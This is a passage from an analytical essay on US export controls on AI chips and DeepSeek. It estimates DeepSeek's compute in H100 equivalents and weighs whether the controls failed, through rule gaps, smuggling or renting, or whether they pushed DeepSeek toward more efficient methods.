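Even if SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 chips was right, that number overstates what DeepSeek could do with them. For training, a fairer measure is the H100 equivalent, the quantity of another chip needed to match the calculating speed of one H100.

1. An H800 counts as one, since only its links are slower.
2. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) puts the H20's computing performance at 6.7 times worse than the H100's. Each H20 therefore counts as 0.15.
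3. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second and an H100 at 989 trillion, so an A100 counts as 0.32.

| Chip | Number according to SemiAnalysis | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| All Hopper chips | 50,000 | 24,500 |
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| Total | 60,000 | about 27,600 |

The 50,000 Hopper chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate have about half the computing power of the 50,000 H100s Wang described, because 60% of them are H20s, which supply only 18% of the total computing power. A headline total for "Hopper chips" or "Nvidia chips" is therefore of little use without a breakdown by model. If the alleged H100s in SemiAnalysis's mix are excluded, DeepSeek's whole stock is equivalent to about 17,600 H100s.

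The conversion applies only to training. An H20 is worth far more than 0.15 of an H100 for serving users, and for the stage of reinforcement learning in which a model generates answers, because its memory is larger and faster. An A100 is worth less than 0.32 of an H100 for a training run like V3's, because it can't do the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used.

### What Liang told investors in 2026

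A newer figure comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In July 2026, a PDF of a purported transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors appeared on the Chinese internet, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that Liang put DeepSeek's computing resources at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series GPUs, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

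The transcript is probably genuine. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round because of the leak, which would be a strange reaction to a forgery. Many outlets have covered the remarks, but all of the coverage depends on one meeting.

If most of the 20,000 had just arrived, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 equivalents shortly before. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's mix, which implies that DeepSeek already had 27,600 equivalents over a year before that. It is much closer to the low estimate from the closed-door discussion, 10,000 A100s and 3,000 H800s, which comes to about 6,200.

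Liang's figure is also uncertain, because "H-series" could mean several chips. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* changed it to "H100", which makes no difference if Liang meant H800s. But if he meant H20s, 20,000 of them would be equivalent to only 3,000 H100s. Liang may also have left out High-Flyer's chips, rented chips, or any that it would have been unwise to mention. A founder raising money to buy hardware has a motive to understate the current stock, although misleading people who are about to invest billions is risky.

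Rented capacity is the biggest gap in all these estimates. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres. That had apparently changed by June 2026, because Amanda Liang (2026), in *DeepSeek hiring points to AI infrastructure ambitions beyond rented compute*, took the company's hiring as a sign that it wanted to rely less on renting. Nobody has published a number for the chips it rented, which could include the Blackwells that probably trained V4.

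### A range for the winter of 2024–25

Each row in the next table adds chips for which the evidence is weaker. The last two columns compare V3's training run with the stock. One shows the 2,048 chips' share of the stock's computing power during the run. The other shows the run's 2.788 million GPU-hours as a share of what the whole stock could deliver in a year of continuous work.

| Stock | Chips | H100 equivalents | V3's share during the run | V3's share of a year |
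|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s and the 2,224 H800s seen in use | 12,200 | 5,400 | 38% | 6% |
| The same A100s with 3,000 H800s | 13,000 | 6,200 | 33% | 5% |
| The same A100s with 10,000 H800s | 20,000 | 13,200 | 16% | 2% |
| Plus 30,000 H20s | 50,000 | 17,600 | 12% | 2% |
| Plus 10,000 H100s | 60,000 | 27,600 | 7% | 1% |

(The 50,000 in the fourth row is a coincidence. It includes the A100s and no H100s, so it is a different set of chips from SemiAnalysis's 50,000 Hoppers.)

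The first row depends only on statements by High-Flyer and DeepSeek, and the true figure is unlikely to be lower unless part of the A100 cluster was no longer running. The last row is correct only if SemiAnalysis is right about everything, including the smuggled H100s and the delivery of every H20. A sensible range is roughly 6,000 to 18,000 H100 equivalents, which excludes the H100s for lack of evidence and includes anywhere from none to all of the H20s. The lower half is more likely, because DeepSeek was serving its users on H800s in February 2025 and because Liang's later figure is hard to reconcile with a large stock.

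Within that range, V3's cluster was between an eighth and a third of the computing power that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared. It was a larger share of what DeepSeek could use, because High-Flyer needed some of the chips for trading. But the run lasted only about eight weeks, so it used roughly 2% to 5% of the chip time available in a year.

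## Judging the claim that the controls failed

DeepSeek probably trained V3 on a chip that was legal when the company bought it, and very likely trained V4 on chips that need a licence for export to China. Critics of the controls cite both models as proof of failure. If they are right, the fault could lie in the wording of the rules, in their enforcement, or in the idea of restricting chips.

### Four goals the controls could have missed

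The same evidence gives different answers for different goals, so a judge has to choose the goal first.

- **Keeping particular chips out of China.** Shipping and customs records are the best evidence here. A model matters only as a clue to which chips trained it.
- **Preventing any strong Chinese model.** V3 alone is enough to show failure.
- **Widening the lead of American laboratories.** This requires measuring the gap over time and estimating how large it would have been without the controls.
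- **Slowing military use.** This requires knowing what AI the Chinese armed forces have and what they would otherwise have had.

The size of the American lead is a fairer test of the controls than whether Chinese companies produce strong models. Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security has never promised to prevent every strong Chinese model. Its newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips.

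The military goal is the hardest to judge. The 2026 rule lists the Bureau's concerns, including better weapons and cyber-espionage, but there seems to be no public measurement of how much the controls have slowed any of them. In 2025, an American official accused DeepSeek of helping China's military. Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether the military would have had more help without the controls.

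### The case the critics make

At a trade fair in Taipei in May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia loses sales to every restriction, so Huang had a reason to say this whether or not it was true. The fall in market share also hurt Nvidia, but protecting Nvidia's sales was not one of the four goals. His point about Chinese chips is more serious, because if China no longer needed Nvidia, Washington would have little left to withhold.

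The lost sales to China may even have helped American laboratories. CSIS points out that after 2022 Nvidia could sell every chip its manufacturer could make, so chips that did not go to China went to other customers, most of them American.

Other critics, who don't sell chips, point to the performance of Chinese models. According to Stanford University's annual AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) "all but erased" the American lead.

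The most persuasive argument that the controls failed is that the 2022 rule allowed a chip nearly as good as the one it banned, the later rules did not keep Blackwell chips from Chinese companies, and Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones. There is good evidence for all three points, but they point to different problems with different remedies.

### A gap in the rule, evasion, or no effect

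| Kind of failure | What happens | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the rule | Companies do something that is legal but defeats the rule's purpose | Lawful sales or rentals of capable chips | Rewrite the rule |
| Evasion | Companies break the rule | Smuggled chips, false paperwork | Enforce the rule |
| No effect | Companies obey the rule and it makes no difference | Strong models trained without restricted chips or close substitutes | Drop the policy or replace it |

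Evidence of smuggling suggests, if anything, that the controls had some effect, though people often take it as proof that they had none. Few buyers would pay a smuggler and risk losing their supply to get chips they could do without.

The history of the smuggling trade supports this. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when Chinese companies could still buy the H800. Its industry sources said that large operations were moving H100s into China by early 2024. Journalists at *The Information* later interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, and each network had evidence of Chinese deals worth more than $100 million. Smuggling on this scale seems to have begun only after the revised rule cut off a supply that Chinese companies wanted. The smuggling is a failure of enforcement, but it also shows that the rule had an effect.

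### V3 and the timing argument

V3 belongs in the first row of the table. The H800 was legal to export to China until October 2023, so the model shows what a laboratory could do with chips that the 2022 threshold allowed. If some of the chips were H100s, which nobody has ruled out, part of the training run relied on evading the controls.

Former officials told CSIS that the government knew internally by December 2022 that the modified chips would defeat the policy, but it took ten more months to change the rule. Most or all of the H800's legal sales took place in that time, so the delay probably did more to supply DeepSeek than the original mistake in the rule.

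V3 is much weaker evidence about the revised rule, because DeepSeek could keep using H800s it already had even if everyone obeyed the new rule. A 2024 model would test the rule properly only if training it required chips that nobody could have bought before the deadline.

The effect of such a rule should grow with time, as the old stock falls behind. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing resources behind leading models have been growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a stock of chips that stopped growing in October 2023 would have shrunk relative to what the leaders use, to about a sixth of its original size when V3 came out and about one forty-fifth by V4's release in April 2026.

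The timing argument needs an end date, because otherwise a defender of the controls could use it to put off judgement forever. For V4 that date has passed. Nvidia had not yet announced the Blackwell generation in October 2023, so no Chinese company can have been using up an old legal supply of those chips.

#### Gregory Allen's split verdict

In his CSIS report, Gregory Allen sees some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, and he attributes DeepSeek's success in large part to the flawed 2022 rule. He rejects the further claim that DeepSeek proved large numbers of advanced chips unnecessary. He expects the controls to have their greatest effect in later rounds of growth, when the leaders use ten or a hundred times as much computing power.

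Allen also asks how far China would have got without any controls. Before 2022, leading Chinese companies were already producing more AI patents than leading American companies and spending nearly as much on data centres. Allen considers it "entirely possible" that China would be ahead by now if it had been free to buy chips. This is a fair question to put to the critics, but the answer is a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened without controls and patents are a poor guide to who will build the best model.

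Allen writes that the controls can keep working only if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and its Chinese manufacturer from offering a real alternative to Nvidia. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the United States has not prevented large-scale smuggling.

### V4 and the chips outside China

Which kind of failure V4 represents depends on how DeepSeek got access to Blackwell chips, and nobody has established that.

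Renting was the easiest lawful route. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. American export controls therefore did not bar a data centre in Malaysia from letting a Chinese company use Blackwells.

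It is less clear whether Chinese companies that bought chips abroad broke the rules or used a gap in them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported that officials feared Chinese companies had bought Blackwell servers legally through foreign subsidiaries, after changes to the rules in May 2025. But CSIS had written earlier that year that such subsidiaries could not legally buy even an H100, and the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China as an existing one.

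| How DeepSeek might have used Blackwells | Legal before November 2026? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Renting them in another country | Generally yes | Gap in the rule |
| Buying them through a foreign subsidiary | Disputed | Gap or evasion |
| Smuggling them into China | No | Evasion |

If the American official was right that DeepSeek's Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia, the company used the last route and violated the controls. If the official was wrong and DeepSeek rented its chips, then V4, like V3, was trained legally, this time using a rental service instead of a chip that was legal to buy. Either way, V4 does not show that the controls had no effect when everyone obeyed them.

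#### What the November 2026 rule changed

The Bureau issued a new rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes its two main parts. First, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt from this requirement. Second, exporters need a licence to send such chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the government sees a high risk that the chips will be passed on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files reports.

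"Large amounts" means a total processing score above 12 million, using the same kind of score as the 2022 rule. An H800 module scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 modules. V3's cluster was 2.7 times that size. A B200 scores about 36,000, so the limit is roughly 330 of those chips, well below the best estimates for either V4 model. A laboratory repeating any of these runs in a single foreign data centre would now need its supplier to have a licence.

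Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau will decide applications case by case rather than presume denial, so the rule could turn out strict or lenient.

Some routes remain open. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, so a company could apparently rent smaller amounts at unconnected sites. That would be awkward for one large training run but fine for many experiments. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 2026) adds that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

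The new rule is good evidence that the old ones had a gap. But Morrison Foerster warns that in the rule's wording the Bureau makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals were legal. The government has an interest in describing past rentals as violations, because that makes its earlier rules look as if they had fewer gaps. No model released so far can show whether the new rule works.

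### Restricted chips in the customs statistics

Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If they were all Blackwells in ordinary eight-chip servers, that would be about 800,000 chips. An estimate this large is directly relevant to the goal of keeping particular chips out of China.

The public part of the method relies on a difference in how two governments record trade:

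1. Taiwan, where much of the world's AI hardware is made, records the country to which it ships a server. China records the country in which the server was made.
2. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's.
3. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, so nearly all of these servers must have passed through other countries.
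4. Dividing the value of the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments by the number of units gives an average price of $350,000 to $450,000. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these must contain advanced AI chips.

From these statistics, SemiAnalysis puts the value of the trade at a minimum of about $11 billion in 2026.

The claim that shipments were routed through other countries is well supported, but several steps from there to the headline estimate are weaker. Trade figures from two countries seldom match, as the paper acknowledges, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The factor of 75 is large mainly because Taiwan's direct exports are so small, and it doesn't indicate how many chips are involved. Customs records also don't identify the chip inside a server or show whether anyone had a licence for it. The average price is the best evidence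 on that point, but it is indirect.

The $11 billion also accounts for much less than 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 each, it would buy about 27,500 eight-chip Blackwell servers. Each draws about 14 kilowatts, so together they would need roughly 0.4 gigawatts, or perhaps 0.5 with cooling. The remaining two thirds or more must come from earlier years, shipments that the statistics miss, or SemiAnalysis's private sources. SemiAnalysis believes the largest flow consists of chips re-exported from the United States, but it reserves the details for paying subscribers.

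The same firm relied on unnamed sources for its estimate that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips. The customs argument is better because anyone can look up the figures and repeat the calculation. It makes a multibillion-dollar trade in restricted chips likely, but the total of 1.5 gigawatts is still one company's estimate. None of this evidence shows where DeepSeek got its own Blackwells.

### How far Chinese models are behind

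Judging the third goal, a wider American lead, requires measuring the gap between the two countries' best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score. It estimates how hard each test is, so a model gains more from passing a difficult test than an easy one.

One can convert a difference in scores into time by finding when American models first reached a new Chinese model's score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.4 in September 2024 and its o1 scored 142.3 that December. A straight line between these two points gives an approximate date for each score in between. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) uses the same method for Kimi K3, calculating a preliminary score from the first published test results.

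| Chinese model | Released | Score | A leading American model at the time | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 136.5 | o1, 142.3 | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1, 142.3 | 2.7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | about 155.5 | Claude Fable 5, 160 | 5.3 months |

These figures are imprecise. V3's score could plausibly be anywhere from 132.4 to 138.3, a range equal to about five months of progress at the recent American pace. Epoch AI also lists the same score for the original December V3 and the improved version of March 2025, so the original may have been somewhat weaker. The table therefore doesn't establish that the gap has doubled since R1.

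Measuring the gap on the day of a Chinese release also shows it at its smallest. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14. For instance, R1 came close to o1 within five weeks of o1's release, but Alibaba's Qwen3 did not pass o1 until July 2025, seven months after o1 came out.

Other tests give quite different results. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put V4-Pro about eight months behind, while the tests that DeepSeek chose to report implied about two. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public, which makes its result harder to manipulate, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the controls. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no such connection, found that V4-Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, were four to seven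 months behind on cybersecurity tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*.

How Kimi K3 compares with other models depends heavily on the subject. The Decoder reports that it ranked first in a comparison of code for web pages, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in a mathematics test where some American models solved close to 90%. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to coding and agent tasks, scaling01 found K3 less than two months behind.

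The Stanford figure of 2.7% is particularly easy to misread because a small percentage gap can reflect a noticeable lag. K3 scored less than 3% below Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's scale, yet that difference amounted to about five months of American progress.

By July 2026 the American lead had not clearly grown since R1, which counts against the controls if they were meant to widen it. OpenAI and Anthropic have released considerably stronger models since July, and no comparable estimate seems to exist for the autumn, so the lead could be larger in December.

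### Why a small gap does not prove that the controls had no effect

A five-month gap could have arisen whether the controls did nothing or kept China from taking the lead. Determining which is true would require knowing what Chinese laboratories would have done with unlimited chips.

Following is also easier than leading, because the leaders' products show what is possible and often how to do it. Chinese laboratories can train on the output of American models, which is called distillation. This costs much less than discovering the same abilities from scratch. CSIS considers the evidence that DeepSeek did this "quite strong", noting that its early models tended to identify themselves as ChatGPT. A laboratory short of chips may therefore keep within a few months of the leaders for a long time without being able to overtake them.

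A gap that stays constant in months can still grow in ability. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. A seven-month gap is 3.5 points at the slower pace and about 8 at the faster one. Epoch AI also found that in 2026 the best open models, many of them Chinese, were only four months behind the best closed ones, but the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

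The gap also reflects only the best model on each side. Two countries could have equally good models while one had enough chips to run its model for a hundred times as many users.

Most importantly, DeepSeek used advanced American chips for V3 and probably for V4. These models are close to American ones, as one would expect if chips matter a great deal and Chinese companies are still getting them. To show that the controls had no effect even when everyone obeyed them, a critic would need a Chinese model near the frontier that depended little on restricted hardware, such as one trained entirely on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek has not claimed that V4 is such a model.

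## Judging the claim that the controls forced efficiency

Some critics think the controls backfired and that the United States made DeepSeek a stronger competitor by keeping it short of chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made this argument nine days after R1 came out, summing it up as "Scarcity fosters innovation". Brookings argued that American laboratories had so much computing power that they felt little pressure to use it well, while DeepSeek's engineers couldn't keep adding the best chips and so looked for ways to train with fewer.

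Brookings made the argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate, and for the final training run they probably are. But accurate figures establish only that V3 was cheap to train, not that the export controls were the reason.

### Three versions of the claim

Later writers developed the idea in different directions. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), from the company that hosts most open models, is cautious, and says only that chip scarcity "likely incentivized" many Chinese innovations. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) drops the "likely" and has hardware limits forcing Chinese developers into efficient methods. By early 2026, The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, was describing a Chinese "parallel innovation ecosystem" that the controls had helped to create. These are at least three separate claims:

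1. **The controls shaped particular techniques.** DeepSeek did some things differently because its chips had slow links.
2. **The controls sped up efficiency overall.** DeepSeek, or Chinese laboratories in general, got more out of their chips than they would have without the controls.
3. **The controls left China better off.** What China gained in efficiency, or in chips of its own, was worth more than the chips it lost.

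Commentators often give evidence for the first claim and conclude the third. The Cipher Brief article at least acknowledges the difficulty, since it also concludes that the controls slowed China's AI development and gave the United States more time.

### What DeepSeek would have built with unrestricted H100s

All three versions compare DeepSeek's actual work with something nobody could observe, namely what the company would have built if it could have bought as many H100s as it could afford. There are a few possibilities:

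- It might have built much the same model, with software that took advantage of the faster NVLink.
- It might have kept the efficient design and used the extra chips for a bigger model, more training text or more experiments.
- It might have built a less efficient model, because with plenty of chips nobody would have bothered to economise.

Brookings more or less assumes the last of these. If the second is right, DeepSeek would have been just as efficient without the controls, which only kept it from training a better model on more hardware.

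V3's cheap network fits the second possibility best, because it could connect eight times as many chips as DeepSeek deployed. The engineers seem to have wanted a cluster that was both large and efficient.

### The cluster High-Flyer built before the controls

High-Flyer's A100 cluster is better evidence of how these engineers behave when nobody restricts their chips. High-Flyer built it in 2021, a year before the first rule, and could have bought Nvidia's standard server, the DGX-A100, which connects all eight chips with NVLink and has nine InfiniBand adapters. Instead, it bought plug-in A100 cards, left out NVLink and gave each group of eight chips a single adapter. According to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, High-Flyer skipped NVLink "to avoid extra costs" and to keep the system stable.

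With no export rule in force, High-Flyer chose connections inside its servers that were slower than those Nvidia later gave the H800. Its engineers report that each server ran large multiplications at 83% of the standard server's speed, for 60% of the price. Counting the network, the cluster cost about half as much as the standard design.

They then wrote software to make up for the slow connections. Their program HFReduce adds up the corrections from different chips on the servers' ordinary processors, so that the GPUs can keep calculating. In one test on an image-recognition model, training took half as long as with the usual software. The main idea in V3's training schedule is also to send data between chips while they calculate, which the team was already doing before the export controls gave it a reason to.

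The paper was written in 2024, after the early decisions, so it may make them look more deliberate than they were. It also contains some evidence for the other side. The company did without fast links while its models were small, but large language models needed them, so it bought NVLink bridges to connect pairs of A100s at 600 GB/s. This makes it more believable that the H800's slower NVLink was a real nuisance to the engineers.

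#### What DeepSeek-V2 can and cannot show

DeepSeek's previous model, V2, is weaker evidence about the effect of the controls than it first appears. V3 took two important designs from it. One is DeepSeek's form of mixture-of-experts, which uses many small experts. The other is multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the record of earlier tokens that a model keeps in memory while it generates text. DeepSeek had already tested both thoroughly in V2, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, so they were not emergency measures for V3.

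But V2 came out in 2024, when the first rule was more than a year old and Nvidia could no longer sell the H800 to China without a licence. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, so none of the company's own inventions can predate the controls, though High-Flyer's earlier work and other people's research can.

| Part of V3 | Earlier history | Older than the controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that hides slow links | High-Flyer's A100 cluster, 2021 | Yes |
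| Mixture-of-experts | Research since 1991, and Google's GShard, which the V3 report treats as a traditional design | Yes |
| Training with fewer bits | Research since at least 2017 | Yes, though not at V3's scale |
| Many small experts, and MLA | V2, 2024 | No |
| No tensor parallelism because NVLink was limited | DeepSeek's H800 clusters | No |

### What laboratories with plenty of chips did

Brookings wrote that Chinese engineers were innovating in ways that their "computing-rich American counterparts" were not. Readers can check this claim one technique at a time, at least for companies that publish their methods.

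The claim that the controls forced efficiency is wrong for mixture-of-experts models. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* dates the industry's shift to this design from GPT-4, although OpenAI never published how it built that model. The French company Mistral released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, and two months later Google described Gemini 1.5 as one. American rules did not stop either company from buying H100s. DeepSeek took the design further than others had, but it did not need a chip shortage to think of it.

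Training with 8-bit numbers fits the Brookings argument better. Zhao and colleagues note that Nvidia's software had supported it for some time, yet no open large model had used it before V3. Meta, with the same software and better-connected chips, trained Llama 3.1 405B in 16 bits. Perhaps Meta had so many chips that it could wait, but it soon adopted 8-bit training too, for Llama 4, a mixture-of-experts family released in April 2025.

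Laboratories with plenty of chips also took up group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a DeepSeek method for reinforcement learning that needs much less computing than the method most researchers had used before. Hugging Face reports that Meta's researchers built on it, and quotes Jerry Tworek of OpenAI saying that it had sped up the work of most American laboratories "in a large way". Evidently a laboratory can want an efficient method without being short of chips. That doesn't settle whether a company with more chips would have invented GRPO as soon as DeepSeek did.

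DeepSeek's chips ran at about the same speed as Meta's, but they should have run faster if scarcity had made engineers get more out of every chip. V3's savings came mainly from its mixture-of-experts design, which Google and Mistral had also chosen, though neither was under any pressure from export rules.

This comparison is biased toward DeepSeek, because it publishes its methods and its main American rivals mostly don't. Hugging Face makes the same point about model designs. OpenAI or Anthropic may have had equivalents of MLA or 8-bit training before V3 without outsiders knowing.

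### V3 and the falling cost of training

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that V3's low cost needed no special explanation, because the cost of training a model of any given quality was falling fast everywhere. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and had called for stricter controls a few weeks earlier. Still, the argument consists mostly of arithmetic that anyone can repeat:

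1. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". Take $30 million as an example.
2. V3 was weaker than Sonnet. Amodei guessed that the difference was worth a factor of two in training cost, so a model as good as V3 would have cost about $15 million at that time.
3. Amodei also guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year. A year later, the same model should cost $15 million ÷ 4, or about $3.8 million.

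Multiplied together, the two factors give an expected eightfold reduction in cost. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for V3, which on these numbers is slightly more than the trend predicted. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

A full year slightly overstates the gap, because V3 was trained before Amodei wrote. Elsewhere in the essay, he says V3 came 7 to 10 months after comparable American models. If costs fall fourfold a year, the expected cost after that time is $4.7 million to $6.7 million, and V3's cost is near the middle of that range.

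The result depends heavily on the yearly rate of efficiency gains. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later review of published estimates, puts the gain in pre-training at several times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about threefold a year from the prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

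*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is the outlier. This analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, measures how quickly later models match a level others have already reached. It also counts gains from post-training, which Ho and colleagues leave out.

| Yearly rate | Factor | Expected cost of a model like V3 after one year |
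|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end of their 90% interval | 1.5 | $10 million |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 | $5.3 million |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | $5.0 million |
| Amodei | 4 | $3.8 million |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | $0.3 million to $0.9 million |
| Cost that DeepSeek reported | | $5.6 million |

(Each row starts from the same $15 million.)

V3 is close to the trend at the central estimates. At the slow end of the interval, it cost little more than half the expected amount, while by MIRI's rates it was more expensive than expected. The starting figure is also uncertain. If Sonnet cost $50 million rather than $30 million, every expected cost in the table rises by two thirds. The rates don't measure quite the same thing either, since some describe computing and others prices. The calculation is good enough to dismiss the idea that V3 broke with all earlier progress,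 but it can't detect an effect of, say, 30% in either direction.

DeepSeek's being on trend also doesn't prove that the controls had no effect. The trend averages the results of many laboratories, which made progress for different reasons. DeepSeek had existed for less than two years and might have fallen behind without the chip shortage.

Amodei's second argument is weaker. He wrote that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies, and that the controls were therefore not the main reason for its innovations. He relied on the estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips, which he acknowledged might not be true. DeepSeek probably had much less computing power than that figure suggests, and so was more constrained than he supposed.

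### Chips and money as motives

DeepSeek's engineers cite both the limits of their chips and money as reasons for economising, but the emphasis varies between documents. Zhao and colleagues, writing for a computer architecture conference, present several of V3's designs as a response to the H800's "hardware constraints". That audience designs chips and expects to hear about the limits of existing ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, written months earlier for AI researchers in general, names "economical costs" as a constant aim and justifies the mixture-of-experts design by the cost of training.

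MLA is a good test of the claim because many people count it among the inventions that scarcity produced. With it, V3 stores 70 kilobytes for each token of a conversation, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. The H800 has slower links than the H100 but the same amount of memory, so using it gave DeepSeek no special reason to save memory. DeepSeek's reason was to serve users cheaply. In 2024 it cut its prices to a thirtieth of OpenAI's, according to Hugging Face, and set off a price war. A company that competes on price needs to save memory whichever chips it can buy.

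The cheap network has a similar history. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* already discusses a possible network of several separate planes, like the one DeepSeek used for V3, and gives cost reduction as the reason.

Small firms have to economise in any country. Zhao and colleagues write that clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips are too expensive for small teams. They mention DeepSeek and Mistral as start-ups trying to build leading models anyway, and Mistral could buy any Nvidia chip it could afford.

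Cost is probably not the whole explanation, though. The controls reduce the supply of good chips in China, which can raise their price, so a decision that engineers attribute to cost may be partly due to the controls. Liang, who is in a position to know, has also said that the bans were the problem and money was not. DeepSeek was probably responding to both cost and the controls, and it seems likely that nobody, perhaps not even DeepSeek, could cleanly separate the two.

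### Nvidia's technical help

Some of DeepSeek's efficiency may have come from Nvidia's help. In the January 2026 letter about Nvidia's records, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek achieve "major training efficiency gains". The records cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

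The letter quotes little that would show how Nvidia helped. It attributes the gains to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", but that phrase and the sentence it quotes about V3's GPU-hours both appear word for word in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Neither passage identifies a technique that Nvidia contributed or how many hours it saved, though the committee may hold more revealing documents.

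In its published reply, Nvidia said that China had "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications", so it made no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. The company did not deny in the reply that it had helped DeepSeek, and it did not describe the help. Moolenaar himself wrote that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial partner entitled to "standard technical support".

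If that is right, Nvidia's help counts somewhat against the claim that isolation made DeepSeek's engineers inventive. Nvidia also supports customers in countries without restrictions, so DeepSeek could presumably have received its advice on H100s too. The strength of this objection depends on how much the advice mattered, which the published evidence doesn't show.

### From a workaround to an advantage

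The first version of the claim is true, but mainly of DeepSeek's decision to train without tensor parallelism. At best, such a workaround lets an H800 work as fast as an H100, the speed DeepSeek would have started with if it had been free to buy H100s.

A general push towards efficiency is plausible but much harder to establish. The most systematic evidence comes from *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, by Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026). They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for six topics related to saving computing power or memory, and counted the contributions by authors at Chinese and American institutions. Chinese contributions rose relative to American ones after October 2022.

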